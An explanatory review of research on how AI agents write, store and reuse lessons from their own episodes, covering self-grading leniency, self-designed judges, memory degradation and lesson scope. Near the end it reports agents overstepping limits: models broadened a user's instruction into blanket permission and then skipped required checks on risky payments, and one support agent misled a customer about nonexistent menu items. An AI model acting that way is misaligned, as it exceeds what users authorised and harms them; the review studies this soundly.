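If inaccurate grades were the main obstacle to learning, giving an agent the true outcomes should reliably help. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which has a model reflect on each episode and edit a growing playbook of advice. The tasks came from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

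| Model | No memory | ACE without true labels | ACE with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 65 | 76 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 52 | 52 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 74 | 60 |

True labels helped two models and hurt the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 14 points lower with them, which put it below its score with no memory. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, true labels helped two of three models.

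Results on AppWorld may understate the value of labels, because the agent can already see that something is wrong when its code crashes. But they fit those of Ye and colleagues, whose agent also had true outcomes and still got worse on shuffled tasks. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the damage to the step in which the model turns episodes into lessons, particularly to repeated rewriting. Xiong and colleagues studied a health-records agent that skipped that step, and it gained far more from strict checking.

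Replacing a lenient grader with a perfect one fixes only part of the problem. A gain from self-graded lessons also doesn't prove that the grades were accurate.

### A model that writes its own judges

A self-grade can do something safer than approve a lesson. It can tell the agent to try again. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, built a system called SelfSuite mainly around this use. It works as follows:

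1. Before deployment, the agent's own model reads the public documents that a new employee would read, such as the company's policy and the list of available tools, along with three sample tasks without answers.
2. From these it writes one to three judges, each with a narrow question, such as whether the final state is correct or whether the agent broke a rule. Some judges can veto an attempt outright. The system then freezes the judges, so they can't drift during deployment.
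3. After each attempt, the system looks up the resulting state, such as the customer's actual booking, and gives it to the judges along with the transcript.
4. If the attempt fails, the system turns the judges' reasons into feedback and the agent tries once more.
5. The system submits the attempt that passed. If both or neither passed, it keeps the first unless the second scored higher by a clear margin.
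6. The model writes lessons from the task. The system counts how often each lesson precedes a success or a failure, as judged by the same suite, and can remove those with bad records.

The researchers tested it with GPT-5.5 on AppWorld and on tau2-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They ran the test five times, each time with a set of 25 tasks from each benchmark. Two of the methods below also received ten expert labels for each of the five task sets. The researchers simulated these labels using the benchmarks' true outcomes.

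| Method | Expert labels | Customer service | Apps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | None | 74.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| ACE | None | 71.2% | 91.2% | 81.2% |
| SelfSuite | None | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| ACE with expert-graded lessons | Ten per set | 77.6% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| SelfSuite with adjusted judges | Ten per set | 79.2% | 89.6% | 84.4% |

Without labels, SelfSuite gained 6.0 points over the plain agent, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 12.3. With labels, it gained 8.0 points (2.2 to 13.8).

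A second set of runs removed parts of the system to find where the gain came from. The full system scored 89.5% and the plain agent 81.7%. Removing the second attempt lowered the score by 7.8 points, which erased the advantage, and the score fell in all five repeats. Removing the memory lowered it by 6.4 points on average, but the score rose in two repeats and fell sharply in three. On customer service tasks, removing the second attempt lowered the score by 14.9 points, to about 71%. This agent still had the lessons, yet it scored below the plain agent's 78%. Each repeat had only 18 or 19 such tasks, so this last difference could be noise, but it gives no reason to credit the lessons.

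The judges themselves varied a great deal. In single runs with newly written judges, they passed just 6% of the airline tasks, although the agent had succeeded on about two-thirds. Such strict judges let through very few failures, at most ten attempts on any set of tasks. The judges in the final labelled version were more permissive:

| Tasks | Wrong attempts passed | Right attempts failed | Tasks retried | Gain from retrying |
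|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 39% | 26% | 37% | 1.5 points |
| Shop | 53% | 25% | 27% | 1.0 points |
| Phone company | 13% | 23% | 39% | 4.6 points |
| Apps (standard set) | 29% | 23% | 20% | 1.5 points |

The shop's judges were the most lenient, but the agent rarely failed there, so only about one in eight of the attempts they passed was wrong. For the airline, it was about one in four. Retrying helped most on the phone company's tasks, where the judges were best at recognising failure.

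These error rates matter less for a retry than for a lesson. If a judge wrongly fails a good attempt, the agent uses some computing time on another and usually submits the first one anyway. But a lesson drawn from a wrongly failed episode may lead the agent to avoid a sound method for months. A builder can therefore let a self-grade trigger a second attempt without counting it as evidence for a lesson.

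### What ten expert labels added

Asgari and colleagues chose ten labels per set of tasks because an expert could realistically grade that many while setting up an agent. They compared two ways of using the labels.

One use of the labeled tasks was to adjust SelfSuite's judges. A fixed procedure used six labeled tasks to propose changes, such as dropping a judge or moving the pass mark, and accepted them only if they improved agreement with the labels on the other four. This version did 2.0 points better than SelfSuite without labels (0.2 to 3.8) and did not do worse in any repeat. The labels can't explain all of the gain, because most of it came on AppWorld and the procedure accepted a change only for the shop. The version without labels used newly written judges in each repeat, so some of the difference may come from which judges the model happened to write. The labels were still useful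 for checking that the chosen judges agreed with an expert.

The researchers also used the ten expert-graded episodes to give ACE a starting playbook. This raised its score by 2.8 points overall (interval −4.6 to 10.2) and 6.4 on customer service (−5.0 to 17.8), but neither result is distinguishable from chance. The researchers' own version of ACE scored 80.4% with true labels on every task, slightly less than with self-grades.

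Collecting ten labels is therefore a safeguard that takes little effort and has a small measured benefit. Ten are too few to show how lenient a grader is, because if the agent succeeds 70% of the time, only about three of them will be failures.

### Why open-ended work is harder

All these experiments used tasks with answers that the agents couldn't see. The factual questions and database queries had reference answers. WebArena, AppWorld and tau2-bench had stored criteria for success, and people had labeled the runs in *OSReward*. Without these, the researchers couldn't have measured leniency. Nobody has a reference answer for the best memo or the best price for a used machine, so an agent's leniency on such work could be 30% or 80% without its builder knowing.

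The remedies are also less effective when results are hard to check. SelfSuite's judges could look up a booking and compare it with the airline's policy. A judge of the client's memo can see that the conclusion comes first, but has no document showing whether this client wants it there. A research agent can check that its sources exist and support its claims, which would catch some bad work, but it can't look up whether the line of research it dropped would have succeeded after another week.

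An agent can easily redraft a piece of writing before anyone sees it, but it can rarely retry a negotiation, because the buyer has already heard the first offer. Judges of prose also have their own problems, such as favoring certain styles.

A builder can still measure leniency on tasks whose results eventually become known. The system should save each self-grade with its date and leave it unchanged when the result arrives. Once enough failures have been found, the builder can count how many the model had approved. If it approved 12 of 30, its estimated leniency is 40%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 58%. The failures that are found may also be easier to spot than those that aren't. But unlike a figure from factual questions, this estimate is based on the agent's own work.

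## When to store no lesson

A builder who knows roughly how many bad episodes pass the agent's own checks can decide whether the agent should store lessons from the episodes that pass. Not storing a lesson protects later tasks if the lesson is wrong, but deprives them of help if it is right. Experiments have measured both effects.

### Three ways to refuse

An agent that stores no lesson from an episode can keep nothing, keep only a record of the episode, or draw a lesson for the current task and discard it when the task ends.

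It makes sense for an agent to keep no record of some tasks, such as when a user asks how to raise a painful subject with a parent. The conversation is private, the agent will never learn how the talk with the parent went, and the same advice may not suit another user's parent. In most other cases the record is worth keeping, because the agent can draw a lesson from it once more evidence arrives.

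### Refusing whatever the agent has not executed

Some builders use a rule known as "No Execution, No Memory" to automate the decision not to store a lesson. The agent writes lessons only at milestones, such as finishing a subgoal or recovering from an error, and only from what it has verified by running a tool successfully. It discards guesses, temporary states and abandoned attempts, although the full log stays in an archive. This is a sensible filter for work on a computer, where an agent that has installed software with a command has good evidence that the command works.

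In open-ended work, a successful tool call proves much less. An email program can confirm that a seller's offer went out, but not that the price was wise. A strict reading of the rule would exclude all four lessons about the client's memos, the line of research, the opening price and the job offer, though the agent could still store facts such as where the client keeps old memos. Almost any lesson would pass a looser reading, because each of those episodes included some tool call that worked, so a builder who adopts the rule has to specify what the execution must confirm.

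The rule also discards failed attempts. That would stop the research agent from abandoning a line of ideas after one bad week, but it can also discard useful lessons. Lessons from failed attempts added about three points to ReasoningBank's success rate on shopping tasks.

### What repeated rewriting does to good lessons

A builder might expect lessons to be safe as long as the evidence behind them is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, which show a few pairs of colored grids and ask the solver to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had the model update its lessons after each one, with the correct solution in front of it. After ten rounds of updates, the model solved only about 54% of the same 19 puzzles. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the share it failed.)

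When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 55.8%. It averaged 70.0% when the model wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, a method that had kept accuracy at 100% in the original run.

They also tried a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory:

| Lessons in view | Average accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
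| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The fall from 100% to 54% seems to overstate the damage. The researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those solutions were probably lucky, since only 58.5% of its attempts on the wider set succeeded. But that luck can't explain why accuracy fell another 17 points between the first pass and the tenth.

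Stronger models showed a similar pattern. In a further test, a coding agent had full control of its own memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it. The researchers measured its accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles as it worked through 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
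| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. The size of the decline is uncertain because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one, even if performance hasn't changed. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory, while GPT-5.5 finished ten points below its own. Newer models may decline less, but these results give builders a reason to keep testing an agent even if its memory helped in the first few weeks.

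### The case for keeping only records

Zhang and colleagues then held the puzzles fixed and varied what GPT-5.4 kept from them. This table shows its accuracy after 400 puzzles:

| What the agent kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons, rewritten after each puzzle | 43.2% |
| Lessons it could add to but not change | 50.0% |
| Lessons it could add or delete but not change | 64.0% |
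| Lessons it could only add, written without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Records in ordinary language | 70.4% |
| Records containing the solution code | 76.6% |

The records did best, and most of the loss came from the way the model maintained its lessons. Accuracy was higher when the model could not edit old lessons, and higher still when old lessons could not influence new ones. Updating the lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of every one also raised accuracy, to an average of 59.0%, probably because the model could see more examples of each type before generalizing.

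Records also did well on more practical tasks. In ALFWorld's simulated household, GPT-5.4-Mini succeeded on 90% of tasks with records and 79% with lessons that ACE, the playbook system, produced without true labels. GPT-5-Mini scored 81% with records and 60% with lessons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92% and 73%. On AppWorld, records beat such lessons for three of four models. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 66% with records and 74% with lessons.

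This is strong evidence against rewriting lessons after every episode, but weaker evidence that records are safe, because the puzzle records all contained correct solutions. When Xiong and colleagues let agents store every episode, right or wrong, and copy from the most similar ones, the agents did worse than if they had stored nothing new. An agent that can't easily check its results should therefore mark a record's outcome as unknown until it learns more, and examine the record as evidence rather than follow it as an example.

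Records also take up far more space than lessons, and an agent can't read thousands of them before each task. At some point it has to generalize from them, but it may not have to store the result.

### How an error outlives its lesson

Suppose a selling agent stores the lesson "opening 15% above target gets a better price" and follows it for ten sales. The builder then decides the evidence was too weak and deletes the lesson. A month later, the agent reviews its records, finds that every good sale began with a high opening offer, and writes the same lesson again. It has no sales with a lower opening to compare, because it opened high in every sale while following the deleted lesson.

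Wang and colleagues use the term *error reproduction* for a loop in which a bad lesson influences what the agent does, the program records what the agent did, and the model draws a new bad lesson from the record. They split the chance of this into three factors: *q*, the chance that the model reads at least one record made while the agent could see a bad lesson; *α*, the chance that it then writes a bad lesson; and *η*, the chance that the system stores that lesson. Each time the model writes a lesson, the chance that a bad one enters the store this way is *qαη*.

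For example, if *q* is 50%, *α* is 40% and *η* is 90%, the chance is 18%. Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the records already made under it. The builder can lower *q* by hiding those records from the model when it writes lessons, or lower *η* by checking new lessons more strictly. To find these records, the system must have logged which lessons the agent was reading during each episode.

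Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as bad if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often in episodes that retrieved it than in those that didn't. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson needed only three retrievals to qualify, and lessons about hard tasks would tend to be flagged along with their descendants even if all of them were sound.

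### Writing a lesson for one task and discarding it

To benefit from lessons without storing them, Wang and colleagues designed a system called Anti-Persistence. It keeps records and outcomes, and handles each new task as follows:

1. It finds up to ten similar past tasks and checks which of four ways of using records worked best on them. The agent can read the records directly, extract patterns of action from successes, build a plan from successes, or work out from failures what to avoid.
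2. It gives each of these methods a score, picks the highest and retrieves up to five suitable records, sometimes with one success added for contrast.
3. Unless the agent is to read the records directly, the model writes guidance for this one task.
4. The agent does the task. The system saves the new record, the method and the outcome, and deletes the guidance.

The score in step 2 is

score = average past reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

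where *N* is the number of similar tasks consulted and *n* is how many of them used the method. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the model had to write guidance. More similar and more recent tasks count for more in the average. The last term favors methods with little evidence. With ten similar tasks, a method that the agent used twice gets a bonus of 0.54, and one that it used four times gets 0.38.

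The researchers tested three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted tasks it had not seen.

| What the agent stored | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records and outcomes, with guidance written for each task and discarded | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
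| Lessons only | 49.0% |

In a more direct test, the agent wrote guidance in the same way but either stored it or discarded it afterward. In all four comparisons, the agent did better when it discarded the guidance. Discarding raised success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7% with Llama-4-Scout, the weaker of the two models tested, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The benefit may therefore be small for the strongest current models, which the researchers did not test.

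Even screened lessons did not always help. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before storage, the lessons-only agent's success rate on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers give no margin of error, but these results suggest that a strong model's approval is not enough reason to store a lesson.

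Anti-Persistence needs known outcomes to choose a method and to separate successes to imitate from failures to avoid. All three benchmarks provide these outcomes. A negotiating agent would have to grade itself instead, and if it graded leniently, it would include failures among the examples to imitate.

A simpler version works without outcomes. Before each memo, the writing agent can read the client's edits to earlier ones and decide where the conclusion should go, without storing that decision. If the client's habits change, the agent will see the new edits the next time it looks. But if the records are misleading, the same model may well make the same wrong decision every time. Reading more records doesn't reliably help. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of records from five to ten, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell from 96.0% to 91.3% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 48.7%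 on shopping.

### What an agent loses by refusing

The strongest evidence against a blanket refusal to store lessons comes from robotics. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot using camera images and the robot's measured position. Before its first attempt at a task, the model watched one demonstration and wrote down the stages and the final state. After each attempt, it reviewed what it had done and rewrote its lessons on procedure, mistakes and recovery.

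The researchers ran eight tasks twice, with 20 attempts at each, to see how much these lessons depended on feedback. The model was given its official result and score after every attempt in one run, but never in the other. For the last five attempts at four of the tasks, they also tested the model with only its notes from the demonstration.

| Lessons available | Mean score, all attempts at eight tasks | Mean score, last five attempts at four tasks | Success rate, last five attempts at four tasks |
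|---|---|---|---|
| None, only notes from the demonstration | Not tested | 71.2 | 35% |
| Written without outcomes | 77.8 | 90.0 | 80% |
| Written with outcomes | 84.4 | 98.0 | 95% |

On those four tasks, lessons written without outcomes raised success three-quarters as much as lessons written with them. An agent that stored no lessons because it had no official result would have missed that whole improvement. Results varied widely by task. Success at installing a gear was 25% without outcomes and 65% with them, while success at inserting a peg was 90% without outcomes and 65% with them. Each figure comes from a single run of 20 attempts, so the averages are more informative than the results for any one task.

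The robot did have other feedback. Its cameras could show whether a dish was in the rack, and it could draw lessons from hundreds of small movements whose effects it saw immediately. The simulator also ended each attempt as soon as the robot completed the task, so a sudden ending may have hinted at success, even though the researchers hid the step count and gave the same closing message every time. A writing agent gets some comparable evidence from a client's edits to a memo, but the agent that recommended negotiating a job offer has much less.

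This experiment also seems to conflict with the damage that Zhang and colleagues found, since the robot's model rewrote its lessons after every attempt and kept improving. The length and variety of the work may explain the difference. Each set of robot lessons covered one task and at most 20 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed agents through hundreds of updates and found that mixing different kinds of task sped up the decline.

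Even with official results, the robot's model sometimes stored a lesson without understanding what had caused the success. In four of its seven training successes at placing pens in a holder, the simulator registered success during a late adjustment, when the pen already appeared to be in place. The model wrote that this did not prove the "exact mechanism", but it recommended late adjustments anyway. With those lessons, it succeeded in only 5 of 20 test attempts. It could have kept the four episodes as records until it had a better explanation.

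### Why a refused lesson teaches nothing

An agent that rejects too many lessons gets no sign of its mistake, because it never finds out whether the lessons it rejected were good. Computer scientists call decisions with such one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, because a shopper who leaves an apple in the bin never learns whether it was good. David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long introduced the model in 1992.

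*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to assistants that save facts about their users. The assistant chooses whether to add or skip each fact it extracts. An added fact starts with a label of 0, which changes to 1 if the assistant later retrieves the fact and a language model judges that it was needed or clearly improved the answer. A label that stays at 0 is ambiguous, because the fact may be useless or may not have been needed yet. The researchers therefore count a fact as unused if its label is still 0 after a set waiting period.

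Their system estimates the chance that a fact will be useful, starting from data on other users and adjusting to the current one. It adds a bonus when the estimate is uncertain, so it stores some facts of doubtful use to learn whether they help.

The researchers compared this system with storing every fact and with asking GPT-5 mini which facts to keep. When the memory was full, each new fact replaced the oldest one. The table shows how often a fact was still in memory when it would have helped, for the smallest memory in a short test and the largest memory in a longer test.

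| Method | Room for 60 facts | Room for 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 17.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 mini decides (four versions) | 23.0–23.9% | 43.5–63.5% |
| Learned system | 24.1% | 76.5% |

Asking GPT-5 mini to be selective about what it stored helped when space was scarce. When there was plenty of space, being selective did much worse than storing everything, because the model discarded facts that users later needed. GPT-5 mini is an old, small model, but a builder who lets any model reject lessons should keep a sample of the rejected ones and check them.

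The results don't apply directly to lessons, because Ji and colleagues predict whether an assistant will reuse a fact, not whether the fact is true. A false lesson that the agent consults every day would be labeled 1 as long as the judge found it helpful. The bonus for uncertain items is also riskier for lessons, because a wrong lesson can lose a sale, whereas an unneeded fact only takes up a slot. A safer way to gather evidence is to store the candidate lesson where the agent can't see it and compare the lesson's predictions with later results.

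### A threshold for storing a lesson

The apple-tasting model leads to a simple rule for deciding whether to store. Let *p* be the chance that a lesson is right, *g* the gain from storing it if it is right, and *h* the harm from storing it if it is wrong, both compared with not storing it. The average result of storing the lesson is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

Storing is better than refusing when this is above zero, which means that *pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or

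*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

Ji and colleagues derive a threshold of the same form for facts, with the cost of storing a useless fact in place of *h*.

For example, when an agent failed 40% of the time and its grader had a leniency of 41%, 77% of the approved episodes had really succeeded (*p* = 0.77).

| Harm if wrong | Chance of being right needed | Average result at *p* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gain | 33% | +0.66*g* |
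| Equal to the gain | 50% | +0.54*g* |
| Twice the gain | 67% | +0.31*g* |
| Four times the gain | 80% | −0.15*g* |

The lesson is worth storing only if the harm from a mistake is less than about 3.3 times the benefit from a success. For an agent that fails 70% of the time with the same grader, *p* is only 0.48, so storing the lesson does more harm than good on average even when the harm from a mistake equals the benefit from a success.

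These values of *p* are probably too high, because a model can draw a wrong lesson from a real success. If one in ten lessons from successful episodes is wrong, and every lesson from a failed episode is wrong, a *p* of 0.77 falls to 0.69. That is only just above 0.67, the threshold when a wrong lesson does twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

The estimates of gain and harm should cover every future use of the lesson. Suppose a right lesson about opening prices would earn $100 on each of the next 20 sales, or $2,000 in total, and a wrong one would lose $400 a sale. If the builder would notice the mistake after two sales, the harm is $800, and the lesson is worth storing only if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. If nobody would notice in all 20 sales, the harm is $8,000 and the required chance rises to 80%. A lesson therefore needs much stronger evidence before it is stored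 if a mistake in it would be hard to detect, and detection is hardest in tasks whose results cannot be cheaply checked.

The gain also depends on what the model would do without the lesson. A current model probably already knows that people can negotiate a job offer, so storing "tell people to negotiate a job offer before accepting" gains almost nothing. The lesson could still do harm if it makes the agent repeat the advice to someone whose offer might be withdrawn. As *g* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%, and the agent should not store the lesson even if it is very likely to be true.

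The memo lesson is easier to justify. If the client didn't want the conclusion first, moving one paragraph back takes a minute, and the agent will see the edit. The research lesson could do a lot of harm, because it would discourage the attempts that could correct it (the hot stove effect). One week's failure is too little evidence for that lesson, but a record of what the agent tried can keep it from repeating the same variations next time.

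## Writing a lesson no wider than its evidence

How the agent words a lesson affects whether the lesson is worth storing. A lesson about every client is less likely to be right than a lesson about one client, and it spoils more work if it is wrong.

### The parts of a lesson

"Put the conclusion first" is an instruction with no condition and no evidence attached. A complete lesson has six parts, shown here for the client's memo:

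| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | When drafting a quarterly memo |
| Action | Put the conclusion in the first paragraph |
| Expected effect | The client leaves the opening where it is |
| Whom or what it covers | This client only |
| Source episodes | The memo of 4 March, in which the client moved the last paragraph to the top |
| Not observed | Why the client moved it, and whether they want the same in letters or longer reports |

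The condition and the coverage together make up the lesson's scope. The condition must describe something the agent can recognize before it acts. The expected effect makes the lesson testable. If the client moves the conclusion back to the end, the lesson is wrong, but no edit could disprove "clients like clear memos." The source episodes are the lesson's *provenance*, the stored link to the evidence behind it.

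Published designs include most of these parts. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that stores, for each lesson, a trigger condition, steps, a purpose, the relevant application, and the identity and outcome of the source episode. They argue that without provenance nobody can find out why a system produced bad guidance.

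*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) measures how much the condition contributes. The system stores corrections that it has tested, such as replacing "over 18" with "18 or over" in a database query when the user asked for people aged at least 18. The same correction is wrong when a user asks for people strictly over 18. On such look-alike tasks, memory made the outcome worse in 11.8% of cases when the system stored conditions, and in 34.2% when the researchers removed them. The system could run each correction to see whether it worked, so it had better evidence for its conditions than a negotiating agent would.

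Neither design has a place to record what nobody observed. In open-ended work, that record is the most important part of a lesson, because it stops a later session from mistaking a gap in the evidence for a finding.

### One sale in three widths

The selling agent proposed the lesson "opening 15% above target gets a better price". It could word this in at least three widths:

| Coverage | Wording | Evidence needed |
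|---|---|---|
| All buyers | "When selling used equipment, open 15% above target to get a better price" | Sales to several kinds of buyer, in strong and weak markets, with high and lower openings for each kind |
| One kind of buyer | "When selling to a dealer who will resell the machine, open 15% above target to get a better price" | Sales to several such dealers, with high and lower openings |
| One buyer, one quarter | "When selling to this dealer before the end of March, open 15% above target to get a better price" | Several sales to this dealer in the quarter, with high and lower openings |

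A purchasing agent would face the same choice between all suppliers, this kind of supplier, and this supplier this quarter.

To justify widening a lesson, the agent needs evidence that varies in whatever the wider wording adds. For example, a lesson about dealers in general needs evidence from several dealers, because twenty sales to one dealer can teach the agent a great deal about that dealer but very little about the others.

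The agent's single sale doesn't support even the narrowest version of the lesson, because a "better" price means better than a lower opening would have brought, and the agent never saw that price. Applying the lesson to fewer cases limits the damage if it's wrong, but doesn't provide the missing comparison. The sale did show that one buyer kept talking after a high opening, so the agent could write: "When selling to this dealer before the end of March, opening 15% above target should still bring a counteroffer. This is based on one sale. I didn't observe the price after a lower opening or the most the dealer would have paid." The agent can test this in its next sale to that dealer.

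### Recording only what to avoid

After a failure, an agent may know that its approach didn't work but not what would have worked. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) built a rule for this situation. They work for The Memory Company, which sells memory for agents, and tested its product, Spark.

Their agent served simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation it wrote one main lesson in a fixed form:

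- **After a success:** WHEN a customer is in this situation, THEN take the action that worked.
- **After a failure, with the correct actions supplied:** WHEN a customer is in this situation, THEN take the correct action.
- **After a failure, with no correction:** WHEN a customer is in this situation, do NOT take the action that failed.

In the last case, the instructions forbid the agent from guessing the right answer. The WHEN clause must name the customer's goal and something the customer visibly did that distinguishes the case from similar ones. If two tested rules cover similar situations but call for different actions, the agent combines them into one rule with a branch for each situation.

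The researchers ran 97 tasks four times each with Mistral Large, an open-weights model. The agent started with an empty store and attempted every task once before repeating any.

| Feedback after each conversation | Success rate | Tasks solved, of 84 the agent never solved without memory | Successes repeated on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 6.4% | 0 | Not comparable |
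| One bit: right or wrong | 10.3% | 5 | 88% |
| Right or wrong, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 22 | 65% |

The one-bit verdict added 3.9 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2), and corrections added another 6.7 (2.3 to 11.1). With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%, but the researchers didn't test the one-bit verdict on that model. Each condition ran only once, so the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

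We can't credit the gain from the one-bit verdict to avoidance lessons alone, because the agent also stored what worked. The feedback was also perfectly reliable, because a program compared the final state of the bank's database with the correct one. An agent that grades its own work can't honestly write that an action was "verified wrong".

Even when the episode really failed, writing an avoidance lesson still requires identifying which action was to blame. *Hippo* uses a more cautious prompt, which notes that one attempt can't distinguish a bad route from a good route followed badly. The prompt therefore forbids blanket prohibitions and asks what to verify on that route next time. For the research agent, this would replace "this line of ideas is not worth pursuing" with "these four variations failed on this dataset; before trying a fifth, check that it changes the assumption they shared".

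Tablan and colleagues also told the agent not to soften its rules with untested alternatives, because they believe agents ignore hedged rules in later conversations. A builder can keep the instruction firm and still be honest about doubts by listing them under "not observed".

### Why lessons come out too broad

A single episode is consistent with many rules. The client who moved a paragraph may want conclusions first, may want recommendations first, or may just have disliked that memo's opening. The model has to choose one of these rules, and systems often push it toward a general one. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, the prompt tells the model to remove names, values and other details of the source task, and to accept a rule only if it is still useful without them. This keeps the agent from storing old answers as lessons, but it would also remove "this client" from the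 memo lesson.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models broaden a user's instruction when they record it for future sessions. Five Claude models did small coding tasks, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers rated permissions on a five-level scale, from one action on one occasion up to irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by two levels on average. One read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

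Those notes were about plain instructions. An agent that has to work out for itself why an episode went well or badly can also get the cause wrong.

**Successes can hide bad reasoning.** *Hippo* describes a memory system that makes eight attempts at each task before writing a lesson. On WebArena's website tasks, a model judge reviewed 7,937 attempts that the benchmark had accepted as correct and flagged 412, about 5%, as lucky. In 345 of these, the agent had given no final answer, often on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A". Two people checked a sample and confirmed 86 of the 94 flags on which they reached a clear verdict. A system that learned only from outcomes would have treated the lucky attempts as good examples.

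The researchers then compared two ways of learning from eight attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How the agent formed its lessons | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 64.2% |
| A separate summary of each attempt | 61.3% |
| One lesson from comparing all the attempts | 70.1% |

Agents did worse with lessons from single attempts than with no lessons. Comparing attempts can show which decision distinguished the successful ones from the failures, although the single-attempt and comparison methods may also have differed in how much text they stored.

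Comparing attempts also helps set the condition under which a lesson applies. In one task, the agent had to find the customer with the most completed orders. Some attempts added up a general order report, and others counted only orders marked complete. The resulting lesson was to use the general report only if orders of every status count.

This method is hard to apply to tasks whose results are hard to check. On WebArena, the judge saw the reference answers. A client won't grade eight drafts of a memo, even if a writing agent can produce them.

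**Failures can lead agents to false explanations.** *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and three learning systems, including ReasoningBank, on household, customer service, shopping and website tasks. For each model, the researchers chose tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agents drew lessons only from further failures, without seeing any grade or correct answer. The researchers then tested the lessons on the tasks they came from and on unseen ones.

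The lessons helped agents solve some tasks they had failed before but rarely helped with new ones. On four WebArena sites, agents using ReasoningBank solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of their failed tasks on a retry, but most did no better on unseen tasks than before learning. With another system, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on unseen shopping tasks fell from 31.1% to 23.8%. One exception was Qwen3.5-27B, whose score on those tasks rose from 21.6% to 32.2% with a system that accepted a change only if it improved results on a separate set of tasks.

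Reviewers traced a sample of lessons back to their episodes. Between 20% and 35% of updates, depending on the model, system and benchmark, had lost a condition or gained unwarranted certainty. In one shopping task, the agent tried to search from a results page and got an error, because it first had to click "Back to Search". The agent understood this but stored a rule that "Back to Search" was the only permitted action on a results page, which would stop it from opening a product.

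Another agent failed to help a phone customer who couldn't find a setting. From that one episode, it concluded that it should pass a customer to a human after three failed explanations. It later followed this rule in two other conversations, and both times it gave up while there were still repairs to try. In one of them, the agent had caused the confusion itself by telling the customer to look for menu items that didn't exist.

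When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct, agents fixed slightly more old failures in all five setups tested. But in four of the five, they still did no better on unseen tasks than with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons applied only to particular steps of the original task. Lessons from successful episodes transferred much better, probably because a success shows a whole procedure that works. However, the researchers selected those successes with a reliable check rather than the agents' own grades.

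### When a narrow lesson reaches the wrong task

An agent may still apply a carefully worded lesson to situations the lesson doesn't cover. Liang and colleagues gave agents either their own notes about skipping confirmation or the original conversation, then assigned high-stakes tasks such as a large payment with a hidden problem. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, they skipped it in 35% to 81% of episodes, depending on the model and type of task. With the original conversation, which made clear that the user was talking about a small chore, the rate was still 10% to 60%.

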